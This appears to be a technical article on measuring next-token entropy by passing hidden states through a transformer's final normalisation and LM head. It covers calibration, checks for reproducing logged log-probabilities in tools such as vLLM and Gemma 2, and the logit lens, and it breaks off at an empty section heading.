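# Measuring next-token uncertainty by projecting hidden states through the language-model head

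## From a hidden state to a next-token distribution and its entropy

Logit entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from the model's fixed vocabulary, which in large models holds around 100,000 entries. At every step the model computes a probability for each entry, the software around it picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The entropy is near zero when one token has almost all of the probability and high when many tokens share it.

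The next-token probabilities come from normalising a hidden state, a vector that typically has a few thousand numbers, and multiplying it by one large matrix. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat these two steps on a stored hidden state and compute the entropy without running the rest of the network. Researchers also apply the steps to hidden states from earlier layers, but the result there is only an estimate, and they disagree about what it means.

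### The path from text to probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the design as a running sum. The model starts by replacing each token of the input with a vector, the token's embedding, which it looks up in a table learned during training. Each layer then adds two updates to that vector. The attention block computes its update from the vectors at the current position and at earlier ones, which is how the word "Scotland" can influence a prediction several words later. The feed-forward block computes its update from the current position alone. Neither block overwrites anything:

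h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state of that layer. For the text "The capital of Scotland is", the model computes one hidden state per token per layer. The hidden state at the last token, after the last layer, determines the model's prediction for the next token.

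The hidden state h goes through a final normalisation before the prediction. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries; *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes it as LayerNorm with the mean and the offset set to zero. In both, the division removes the overall length of the hidden state, so doubling every entry of h leaves Norm(h) unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

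The LM head, also called the unembedding matrix, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised hidden state gives one score per token, the logit: the dot product of that token's row with the vector. Some models learn this matrix separately, and others reuse the table of input embeddings. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the model needs one more operation to get probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

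p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Z, where Z = exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … over the whole vocabulary

The complete path is then

p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

with W for the LM head and h for the last hidden state. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the same formula in their own notation. Other papers drop the normalisation when they write it down. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on models that reason in hidden states instead of words, has softmax of W times h over a temperature, with no Norm. In a model that has a final normalisation, that shorthand is correct only if h has already been through it, and a reader who copies the formula literally onto a raw residual-stream vector will get wrong probabilities.

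Because the residual stream is a sum and the LM head is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logits into a contribution from each attention head and feed-forward block. The normalisation divisor depends on the whole vector, so the split works only with a single divisor, computed from the full hidden state and treated as a constant.

### Entropy, and a misleading name

For the distribution p, Shannon entropy is

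H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy H is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. H is zero when one token has all the probability. Its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens.

Entropy is a better measure of next-token uncertainty than variance because token ID numbers are arbitrary, so their average or spread means nothing. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Lens* that entropy reduces a distribution over the vocabulary to one number that does not depend on the order in which the tokens are listed.

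"Logit entropy" is the entropy of the probabilities that softmax produces from the logits. The logits themselves have no entropy because they are not probabilities. Some uncertainty scores use the raw logits instead. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes one, on the grounds that normalisation discards information that could separate cases with equal entropy. Adding a constant to every logit can change such a score but does not change the entropy.

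The entropy does have a convenient expression in terms of logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log p(v) = z(v) − log Z. Substituting this into the definition,

H = −Σ p(v) (z(v) − log Z) = log Z − Σ p(v) z(v)

because the probabilities sum to one. So H is log Z minus the expected logit, that is, the average logit with each token weighted by its own probability. The training library verl computes entropy this way and describes the formula as numerically stable. The textbook formula can fail on a computer, where a very small probability rounds to zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. The library also has a version that works through the data in chunks and converts each chunk to 32-bit numbers first. That precaution is worth copying, since many models run in 16-bit formats and log Z and the expected logit can both be large numbers with a small difference.

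Adding the same constant c to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the entropy, so both depend only on the differences between logits. The shift multiplies every exponential, and therefore their sum Z, by exp(c), which cancels in the probabilities. Both log Z and the expected logit rise by c, so their difference, the entropy, stays the same.

Scaling is another matter. Multiply every logit by a positive number s and the ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the differences stretch or shrink and the entropy changes with them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the exact rate:

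dH/ds = −s · Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits under the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so a larger s always means lower entropy, except when all the logits are equal. As s grows without limit, all the probability moves to the top token (if there is a single one), and as s goes to zero the distribution becomes uniform. The temperature setting that users of language models know is 1/s. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that choosing a temperature effectively means choosing a different language model. For entropy this has a practical side: *Lapras* puts the temperature inside the softmax before computing H, as other papers do, so published values are comparable only at equal settings. All values below are at temperature 1.

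The guarantee applies only to a single position. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model that generates two tokens and show that raising the temperature at each step can lower the entropy of the whole sequence. One first token makes the second nearly certain, while the other leaves two options almost equally likely. A higher temperature puts more sequences on the nearly certain branch, and over some range of temperatures this outweighs the extra randomness at each step.

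### An example with four tokens

For a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 31.19 and log Z is 3.44. Dividing the exponentials by Z gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The expected logit is 2.49, so the entropy is H = 3.44 − 2.49 = 0.95 nats. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the entropy unchanged, since 13.44 − 12.49 is also 0.95. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling the logits.

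| | Halved: 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | Original: 3, 2, 1, 0 | Doubled: 6, 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 |
| log Z | 2.29 | 3.44 | 6.15 |
| Expected logit | 1.04 | 2.49 | 5.69 |
| Entropy H (nats) | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Effective tokens, exp(H) | 3.47 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
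| Rényi entropy, order 2 (nats) | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The same token ranks first in all three columns, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce the same text from each. A network's uncertainty can therefore rise or fall without changing the generated text.

Raising a single logit can increase or decrease the entropy, depending on the token. *STARE* (2026), a paper on keeping entropy stable during reinforcement learning, derives the rate at which H changes with the logit of token v as p(v) × (−log p(v) − H). In the original example, raising the top token's logit lowers the entropy, initially by 0.33 nats per unit, while raising any of the other three increases it. The four rates sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the entropy unchanged.

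### Related measures

The simplest alternative to entropy is the probability of the top token, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. When the top token has probability 0.5, H is 0.69 nats if one other token has the remaining half and 4.15 nats if 1,000 tokens share it equally.

The gap or ratio between the two highest probabilities shows whether the leading token has a close competitor, but it ignores every token from the third down. Storaï and Hwang (2024), in *HARP*, rejected such a ratio for this reason. Their method runs the model a second time on a perturbed input when the next token looks uncertain, which they define as a Shannon entropy above 1.0 bit. The four-token example, at 1.37 bits, would have triggered a second run.

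The effective number of tokens, exp(H), makes entropy easier to interpret. *Lapras* defines it as the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The original example has 2.58 effective tokens out of four. But this number can be misleading if read as a count of actual candidates. If one token has probability 0.5 and 1,000 others share the rest equally, exp(H) is about 63, although there are 1,001 possible tokens and arguably only one serious candidate.

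Rényi entropy makes the weight on rare tokens adjustable. For an order α, any positive number other than 1,

H(α) = log(Σ p(v)^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. A higher order gives more weight to the most probable tokens: at order 2, the effective number for that same long-tailed case drops from 63 to 4. As α goes to infinity, the formula gives −log of the top probability, so top probability also belongs to the family. As α goes to zero, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so this limit is always the logarithm of the vocabulary size and is useless here. A theorem that Mattei and Loureiro take from older work on inequalities shows that halving or doubling the logits moves all the useful members of the family in the same direction.

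The surprisal of the token v that occurs is −log p(v). In the original example, the four possible surprisals are 0.44, 1.44, 2.44 and 3.44 nats, and their probability-weighted average is the entropy H. Entropy is thus the expected surprisal before the token is known, if tokens follow the model's own distribution. *ARES* (2025), which treats token entropy as a sign of hesitation in reasoning, notes that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. An unlikely token drawn from a low-entropy distribution has high surprisal but does not change that distribution's entropy.

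Every measure except the top probability, the gap and surprisal needs the full distribution, which users of commercial models often cannot get. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) computed entropy from the log-probabilities that vendors such as OpenAI expose, and describes the results as likely a slight underestimate. Summing only the available terms always gives an underestimate, because every missing term is positive, but the size of the error depends on the tail. For the distribution with 1,000 tokens sharing half the probability, the 20 most probable tokens contribute only 0.42 of the 4.15 nats. Anyone with the model's weights and a hidden state can avoid this error by computing the full distribution.

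None of these measures compares two distributions. Reverse the logits of the example, to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the entropy is still 0.95 nats although the former favourite is now the least likely token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

is zero only when the two are identical, and between the original example and its reversal it is 1.99 nats. The order of the arguments matters. Between the original and the halved logits it is 0.093 nats one way and 0.111 the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and equals the entropy of the midpoint distribution minus the average entropy of the two, an identity that *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction* (2025) derives for any number of distributions. For the original and halved logits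 it is 0.025 nats.

### Spread, calibration and truth

Entropy measures only how spread out the output distribution is, but people often want to know whether the probabilities are reliable or whether the model's answer is true.

A model is reliable in this sense, or calibrated, if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated model can still have high entropy. For example, a model that predicts a fair coin at 50–50 is calibrated and has 0.69 nats of entropy. Rescaling the logits can correct overconfidence without changing the top token, and temperature scaling has long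 been used for this purpose in classifiers.

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish a language model's calibration on the next token from its calibration on answers to questions. Citing earlier experiments, they report that models are somewhat well calibrated in both senses after pretraining on text, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before answering, worsen calibration. The same probability can therefore be less reliable after such training than before it.

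*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) states as a small theorem that the weights, temperature and context determine the entropy, and that no variable in the computation represents whether the next token will be correct. Two contexts can have equal entropy even if one repeats a familiar pattern and the other requires an extrapolation that the training data do not support. There may still be a statistical link between entropy and error, but it has to be measured for each model and task.

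AUROC is the standard measure of how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so entropy in nats, entropy in bits and exp(H) at a single position all have the same AUROC, and none of them needs to be calibrated to have a high one.

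In very small models, next-token entropy can fail to indicate wrong answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that these models tend to answer multiple-choice questions in two to five tokens, with no reasoning, and give each token a probability above 0.999 even when the answer is wrong. Entropy is below 0.001 bits for right and wrong answers alike, and no threshold separates them. In one case, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "D" at zero entropy when the correct option was B. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, and the entropy over those answers was 1.92 bits.

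The paper concludes that sampling reveals uncertainty that token entropy hides, but this seems premature. Five draws from a distribution with 0.999 on "D" would all be "D" more than 99% of the time, so the varied samples must have come from a different distribution, perhaps one at a higher temperature or after different preceding text. The comparison is still a useful warning about near-zero entropies, but it does not show two measurements of the same prediction.

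*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that high entropy during a chain of reasoning can come from productive exploration or from confusion, and that low entropy can accompany a sound conclusion or a premature commitment to a wrong one.

A more ordinary source of high entropy is that there are many ways to say the same thing. In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, a model asked for the capital of Scotland might write "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" or "It is Edinburgh". If the opening words "The" and "It" each have probability 0.5, the entropy at the first token is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model split evenly between "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow". Averaging over the whole answer does not remove the ambiguity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the average token entropy of an answer as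 requiring little compute, since it needs only one generation, but as computed entirely in token space. Semantic methods sample several answers and compare them by meaning, so the two sentences about Edinburgh can count as one. This requires several generations and a reliable way to decide when two answers agree.

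## Recomputing the output probabilities from the final hidden state

Passing a saved final hidden state through the final normalisation and the LM head must reproduce the model's own output distribution, apart from rounding. This check isn't possible for earlier layers, because the model never turns their hidden states into probabilities. Researchers who plan to read earlier layers should therefore test the same code on the final layer first.

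Some coding errors leave the top token unchanged, so they don't affect accuracy scores. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, measured the accuracy and calibration of three language models at every layer as they classified news articles as real or fake. They state that the readout from the last layer reproduces the model's true logits, and their final-layer results depend on this. On one dataset, they report 86.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.016 for Llama-3-8B. Multiplying every logit by the wrong constant would not change that accuracy but could make the calibration error several times larger.

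### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and save the last hidden state and the logits from that same run.
2. Find out whether the saved state has already been through the final normalisation. If it hasn't, apply the normalisation once, with its learned gain and any offset.
3. Multiply by the LM head in the number format that the model uses for this step, and add the head's bias if it has one.
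4. Apply any further operation that the model performs on its logits, such as a cap or a scaling factor.
5. Convert both sets of logits to 32-bit numbers and compute log p(v) = z(v) − log Z for every token.
6. Compare the two sets of log-probabilities position by position.

The conversion in step 5 avoids a rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, neighbouring numbers around −10 are about 0.06 apart, so a log-probability stored in that format can be wrong in the second decimal place.

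Four numbers are enough to compare the recomputed distribution with the model's output. The largest log-probability difference over the vocabulary is the most sensitive, but it often comes from a token that the model would almost never produce. The KL divergence from the model's output to the recomputed distribution weights each token's log-probability difference by the model's probability for that token. Top-1 agreement shows whether both distributions have the same most likely token, and the entropy difference shows how much an error would change the uncertainty estimate. None of the four is sufficient alone, as some of the errors below show.

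### Capturing the right vector

Most researchers run open models with Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns hidden states as a list, with the embeddings first and then one entry per layer. The list for a 32-layer model therefore has 33 entries, and entry 0 holds the embeddings.

Models with custom code can depart from this layout. NVIDIA's *model output utils* warns that some store only the final hidden states, in a single array indexed by text, position and vector entry. Taking the last element of that array returns the last text in the batch instead of the last layer. If the batch holds only one text, this is the right data, so the error appears only with larger batches. A user called zyccyz reported in *All hidden states dont contain last hidden states* that a Qwen model's list seemed to lack the final state.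 Nobody has confirmed that report, but one line of code can check a model's list by counting its entries.

Position indices are also easy to get wrong. The hidden state at position t gives the probabilities for the token at position t + 1, so the probability of a token in the text comes from the state one position earlier. When generation software caches earlier computations to avoid repeating them, Hugging Face returns a last hidden state only for the newest position, so indices based on the whole text are no longer correct.

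In one forum post, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user tried to reproduce a model's output from the saved states and failed. The code has several of these problems. At every generation step, it takes the prediction at the first position. The first step covers the whole prompt, so this is the prediction after the prompt's first token, which can't depend on the question because the question comes later. That probably explains the complaint in the title. The code also computes one mean and one standard deviation over all positions, when each position needs its own. Finally, it normalises every state by hand, which is a mistake for the last state if the library has already normalised it.

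A misalignment of one position is easy to miss when comparing average entropy. Each recomputed distribution is correct but is compared with the model's output at an adjacent position, so the average entropy over a long text barely changes, while top-1 agreement falls sharply. Repeating the comparison with the positions shifted by one in each direction identifies the error.

### Normalising exactly once

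Hugging Face warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states may not equal `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the final state before returning it. A researcher can check this for a given model by comparing the two. If they are identical and the LM head takes `last_hidden_state` as its input, the saved vector needs no further normalisation.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) read hidden states from Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models at several points in each layer, and applied a normalisation only if the captured vector was not already the output of one. Any normalisation applied to the final state has to be the model's final one, because the normalisations within each layer have different gains and their outputs are not valid inputs to the LM head.

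A vector can also be partly normalised. The plots in *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens, use activations after division by the standard deviation but before the learned gain and offset. Feeding such a vector straight into the LM head omits the gain and offset. Normalising it again applies them correctly, because a second division doesn't change a vector that has already been divided by its standard deviation.

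A toy model shows what happens otherwise. Its hidden state is (3, 4), its final normalisation is RMSNorm with gains of 2 and 0.5, and its LM head uses the two normalised entries as the logits of tokens A and B. The root mean square of the state is 3.54.

| | Normalised once (correct) | Not normalised | Normalised twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 1.70, 0.57 | 3, 4 | 2.68, 0.22 |
| Probability of A | 0.756 | 0.269 | 0.921 |
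| Entropy (nats) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| KL from the correct distribution (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Without normalisation, the top token is wrong but the entropy is off by only 0.03 nats, so someone who compared only entropies would accept the result. Normalising twice gives the right top token in this example but halves the entropy. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a second pass can also change the top token, because it applies the uneven gains again.

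If all the gains are equal, the second normalisation has no effect. Programmers often test their code on a tiny, untrained model, where every gain is still at its starting value of 1, so these tests cannot detect double normalisation.

### Operations after the LM head

Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, limits the size of its logits with a step called soft-capping:

z′ = c · tanh(z / c)

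Tanh approaches 1 for large inputs and −1 for very negative ones, so every capped logit lies between −c and c. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 30 as the default value of c. At that value, logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, which shrinks the gap from 5 to 3. If these were the only two tokens, the top probability would fall from 0.993 to 0.952 and the entropy would rise from 0.04 to 0.19 nats.

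Soft-capping preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks every gap between their logits. Code that omits it therefore has perfect top-1 agreement but always underestimates the entropy. The cap must come before any constant is added to the logits. Subtracting the largest logit, a common trick for numerical stability, doesn't change the softmax output if done after the cap, but doing it before produces wrong probabilities because it changes the tanh output nonlinearly.

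Some software needs separate code to soft-cap the logits. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, the code change *llama: Add attention and final logit soft-capping* puts the division, the tanh and the multiplication directly after the LM head. The output layer in NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma2 provider* includes the capping, so multiplying the hidden state by that layer's weight matrix instead of calling the layer gives uncapped logits.

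Other model families, such as IBM's Granite and Cohere's Command R, multiply or divide all their logits by a constant from the configuration file. Forgetting the constant has the same effect as using the wrong temperature. Halving the logits in the four-token example from the previous section produces a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats, but an error of 1.15 in the log-probability of the least likely token.

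Developers also pad the vocabulary by adding unused rows to the LM head, because hardware handles some matrix sizes faster. The model can therefore have more logits than there are entries in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Padding is harmless if both sides of the comparison treat it the same way. If one side drops the unused entries and they had a total probability of m, that side's log-probability for every real token rises by −log(1 − m), which is about 0.001 for m = 0.001. This offset is easy to recognise because it is the same for every token.

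### Sampling settings in the logged probabilities

A correctly recomputed distribution can also differ from the logged one, because software may record probabilities after adjusting them for sampling. These adjustments include temperature, penalties on repeated tokens, top-k filtering (which keeps only the k most probable tokens), and top-p filtering (which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p).

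vLLM, a widely used inference engine (a program that runs models efficiently for many users), offers both kinds of record. Its current version returns raw log-probabilities by default, from before all these changes, and a setting switches to processed ones. Raw values are the right reference for the output distribution. The meaning of "processed" has itself changed: according to a reply in the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, the processed values in that version of vLLM reflect all the filters, where previously they reflected temperature but not every later step. A saved log-probability is hard to interpret without the version and the setting.

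Filtering can show up in the reported probabilities. In the thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a user posted the top 20 tokens from vLLM, and 17 of them had a probability of exactly zero. Those 17 were tokens 0 to 16, the first entries in the vocabulary. Softmax alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a filter that kept only three tokens would, because the software would have to fill the rest of the list with tokens tied at zero. When a filter keeps tokens with a total probability of S, the log-probability of each kept token rises by −log S, and that of every other token becomes minus infinity.

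*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes this problem in PipelineRL, a system for training language models by reinforcement learning. In PipelineRL, vLLM generates text and logs the probability of each token it draws, and separate training code recomputes those probabilities. After the vLLM upgrade, the training metrics and reward drifted away from those of the old setup, partly because the new version logged raw values while the training code needed processed ones. Changing the setting to log processed values brought the average ratio between the two sets of probabilities very close to 1, but other metrics, including KL and entropy, still showed a mismatch.

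There is a mathematical reason why the average ratio could not reveal the rest. If the engine draws tokens from a distribution p and the trainer computes q, the average of q(v)/p(v) over the drawn tokens is

Σ p(v) · q(v)/p(v) = Σ q(v) = 1

for any q, as long as p gives every token some probability. So a token-level average near 1 shows that the engine logged the distribution it sampled from, but it says nothing about whether p and q are the same.

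The errors so far can be told apart by their effects on the four tests:

| Cause | Largest log-probability difference | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement | Recomputed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation missing or repeated | Large | Large | Usually reduced | Too high or too low |
| Positions shifted by one | Large | Large | Very low | Wrong at each position, right on average |
| Soft-capping omitted | Often largest for rare tokens | Grows with the size of the logits | Perfect | Too low |
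| Wrong scale or temperature | Often largest for rare tokens | Depends on the factor | Perfect | Too high or too low, consistently |
| Filtering in the logged values | Infinite | −log S | Perfect | Too high |
| Padding on one side only | Same small offset for all real tokens | Usually tiny | Perfect, unless an unused entry ranks first | Almost right |
| 16-bit rounding | Around 0.1 or less | Below 0.002 nats | Differs only at near-ties | Almost right |

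### Rounding, batches and different software

The figures in the last row follow from the number format. Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart and rounding moves a logit by up to 1/16. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps eleven, so its error in the same range is at most 1/128. In 32-bit format, the error is at most about one millionth.

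If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, log Z also moves by at most ε, and a log-probability by at most 2ε. For bfloat16 logits with a magnitude below 32, the log-probability limit is 0.125 nats. Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence to ε²/2, or 0.002 nats. Rounding can change the top token only if the two leading logits are within 0.125 of each other, so a disagreement at a larger gap is a bug. These limits cover only the rounding of the final logits, but a KL divergence of 0.1 nats is fifty times larger than that rounding can produce.

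Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Programs usually add in 32 bits, which makes the effect far smaller but doesn't remove it. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, often add in an order that depends on how many texts they process together. The same prompt can therefore have slightly different logits depending on what else is in the batch.

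If the hidden state and the logits are saved in a single run, any difference between the saved and recomputed logits comes from the readout. If they come from separate runs, the comparison also includes the small differences that built up through the whole network.

Differences between programs are harder to remove. After correcting the log-probability setting, the PipelineRL developers also had to switch off some of vLLM's default optimisations and change how it received new weights during training. One of those optimisations reuses stored computations when two prompts start with the same text, and after an update it can return results computed with the old weights. Saved hidden states also become outdated when the weights change.

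The last correction in *vLLM V0 to V1* concerned the LM head, which the training code computed in 32 bits and vLLM did not. With a 32-bit head in both, the new setup closely followed the old one in reward, KL and entropy. The developers note that the MiniMax-M1 team traced a similar mismatch to the same step and fixed it the same way. They rely on single training runs and added the 32-bit head last, so its separate contribution is uncertain. They plot the gaps over training, with the average ratio's deviation from 1 magnified 10,000 times, rather than giving KL divergences that a reader could use as a threshold.

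They also tried kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, but the mismatch persisted. Such kernels make a program's results consistent across batches, but programs with different kernels can still disagree. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers checked every kernel in the forward pass of vLLM and of the training library TorchTitan, then used vLLM's batch-independent kernels and combined operations in both. The two programs then gave bit-for-bit identical results. Different programs can therefore reproduce each other's results exactly if they are made to do the same arithmetic.

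Two settings in Hugging Face's Llama 2 documentation raise the same issue on a smaller scale. One compresses the model's weights to 4 bits, and a readout with the uncompressed weights would not match the compressed model's output. The other changes how the library computes linear layers so that the logits match the original ones more closely.

### Checking against a few top log-probabilities

Many services return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, typically up to 20. vLLM has the same default limit, but a user who runs it can raise the limit to the full vocabulary. Some commercial models return no log-probabilities, so Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from their experiments in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

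Someone who has the weights and the hidden state can still test the readout thoroughly against 20 logged log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits (the capped logits in Gemma 2), because log Z cancels. So in a plot of the recomputed log-probabilities against the logged ones, a correct readout puts all 20 points on the diagonal. A straight line with a different slope indicates a wrong temperature or scaling factor. A line parallel to the diagonal indicates a wrong log Z, which padding or filtering can cause. Missing soft-capping bends the line, and rounding scatters the points slightly around it.

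For the KL divergence, one can merge the unseen tokens into a single entry in each distribution. This gives a lower bound on the true divergence, because merging can hide differences between the distributions but not create them.

Without the weights, nobody can recover log Z or the missing probabilities, but the entropy has firm limits. Let K be the number of known tokens, n the size of the vocabulary, and r the probability that remains after subtracting the known ones from 1. The known tokens contribute

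A = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

to the entropy. The remaining contribution is smallest if a single token has all of r, and largest if the n − K unseen tokens share it equally:

A − r log r ≤ H ≤ A + r log((n − K) / r)

If the five known probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, these tokens contribute A = 1.114 nats to the entropy, and the remaining probability r is 0.02. The lower limit on the entropy is 1.114 + 0.078 = 1.19 nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the upper limit is 1.114 + 0.295 = 1.41 nats. The limits differ by r log(n − K), so narrowing the gap to 0.01 nats with this vocabulary would require the known tokens to cover more than 99.9% of the probability.

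The lower limit can often be raised, because no unseen token can be more probable than the least likely known one, p(K). If r is larger than p(K), it must be split among several unseen tokens. The entropy is then smallest when as many of them as possible have probability p(K) and one more has whatever is left. In the earlier example of one token at 0.5 and 1,000 tokens sharing the other half, the simple lower limit from the top 20 is 0.77 nats. But every unseen token has at most 0.0005, so at least 981 of them must share the remaining 0.4905. This raises the limit to the true entropy, 4.15 nats.

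*Certain but not Probable?* used the simple lower limit as its estimate when comparing the entropy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek with the theoretical entropy of random choices, such as a coin flip or a card from a deck. It put all the probability outside the top 20 tokens into one token labelled "other". A distribution over 21 entries can have at most 4.39 bits of entropy, but seven of the ten tasks have higher theoretical values, up to 8.51 bits for a random date. At a single token position, the estimate would therefore have been too low even for a perfectly random model. The coin flip avoids this problem because its theoretical entropy is only 1 bit. On that task, GPT-4.1 answered "heads" every time, with an estimated entropy of 0.0002 bits.

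## Reading earlier layers: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The final normalisation and the LM head accept any vector of the right size, so the same code also runs on the hidden state after layer 10 or layer 20. The result is always a valid probability distribution, so its entropy can always be computed. There is no logged distribution for those layers to compare it with, so researchers judge these readings indirectly, mainly by how close they are to the final output and by whether the model depends on the same information as the readings do.

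### The first readings, from GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, the original logit-lens post, the blogger nostalgebraist focuses on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. Vectors at both ends of the network can therefore be expressed as tokens, and nostalgebraist wanted to know whether the vectors in between could be too.

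The main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. One pair of plots shows the most probable token at every second layer. Many of the early predictions are wrong but sensible. After "an aut", an intermediate layer ranks "oreceptor" first before the model predicts the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the prediction is "million" at first and later a comma, but the text continues with "billion".

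Another plot shows how the model's final top token ranks at each layer. The token is usually near the top by the middle of the network, and nostalgebraist concluded that most of the uncertainty was gone by then. Rank is weak evidence for that, because a token can rank first in an almost flat distribution with very high entropy.

The last set of plots shows the KL divergence from the output distribution to each intermediate one. It drops abruptly after the first layer and then declines smoothly. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that GPT-2 discards the input token immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine a guess about the next token. The commenter Gurkenglas objected that KL is not a distance, so a large jump relative to the output does not show how far the distribution has moved from the input. nostalgebraist then plotted the KL from the input instead and found a much smaller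 jump. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, so some trace of it remained.

The readings can also miss information that the model later uses. In one prompt, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears and then begins again. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top reading only in the last layers. Until then, the information needed to copy it is either at another position or in a form that the LM head does not decode.

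### What the logit lens leaves out

If h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F(k) is everything that layer k adds, a model with L layers ends at

h(L) = h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + F(ℓ+2) + … + F(L)

so the output distribution is

p = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L)))

The logit lens computes

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ)))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) uses this comparison to show that the logit lens sets the updates from all layers after ℓ to zero, which gives exactly what the model would output without those layers.

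Deleting any single layer except the first does little damage. Belrose and colleagues showed this by removing one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and measuring the loss on ordinary text. They also compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss. In every layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed slightly in the direction that improves the prediction. Both results fit the idea that a transformer refines its prediction step by step. But deleting the last 20 layers together is a much larger change than deleting one, and training does not prepare a model for it.

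Different layers may also store information in different forms. nostalgebraist notes that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the hidden state by an arbitrary angle at every layer. No information would be lost, but the logit lens would return nonsense. Two features of transformers discourage this. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a direction keeps its meaning unless some layer changes it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and their strength varies between models.

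### Where the readings fail

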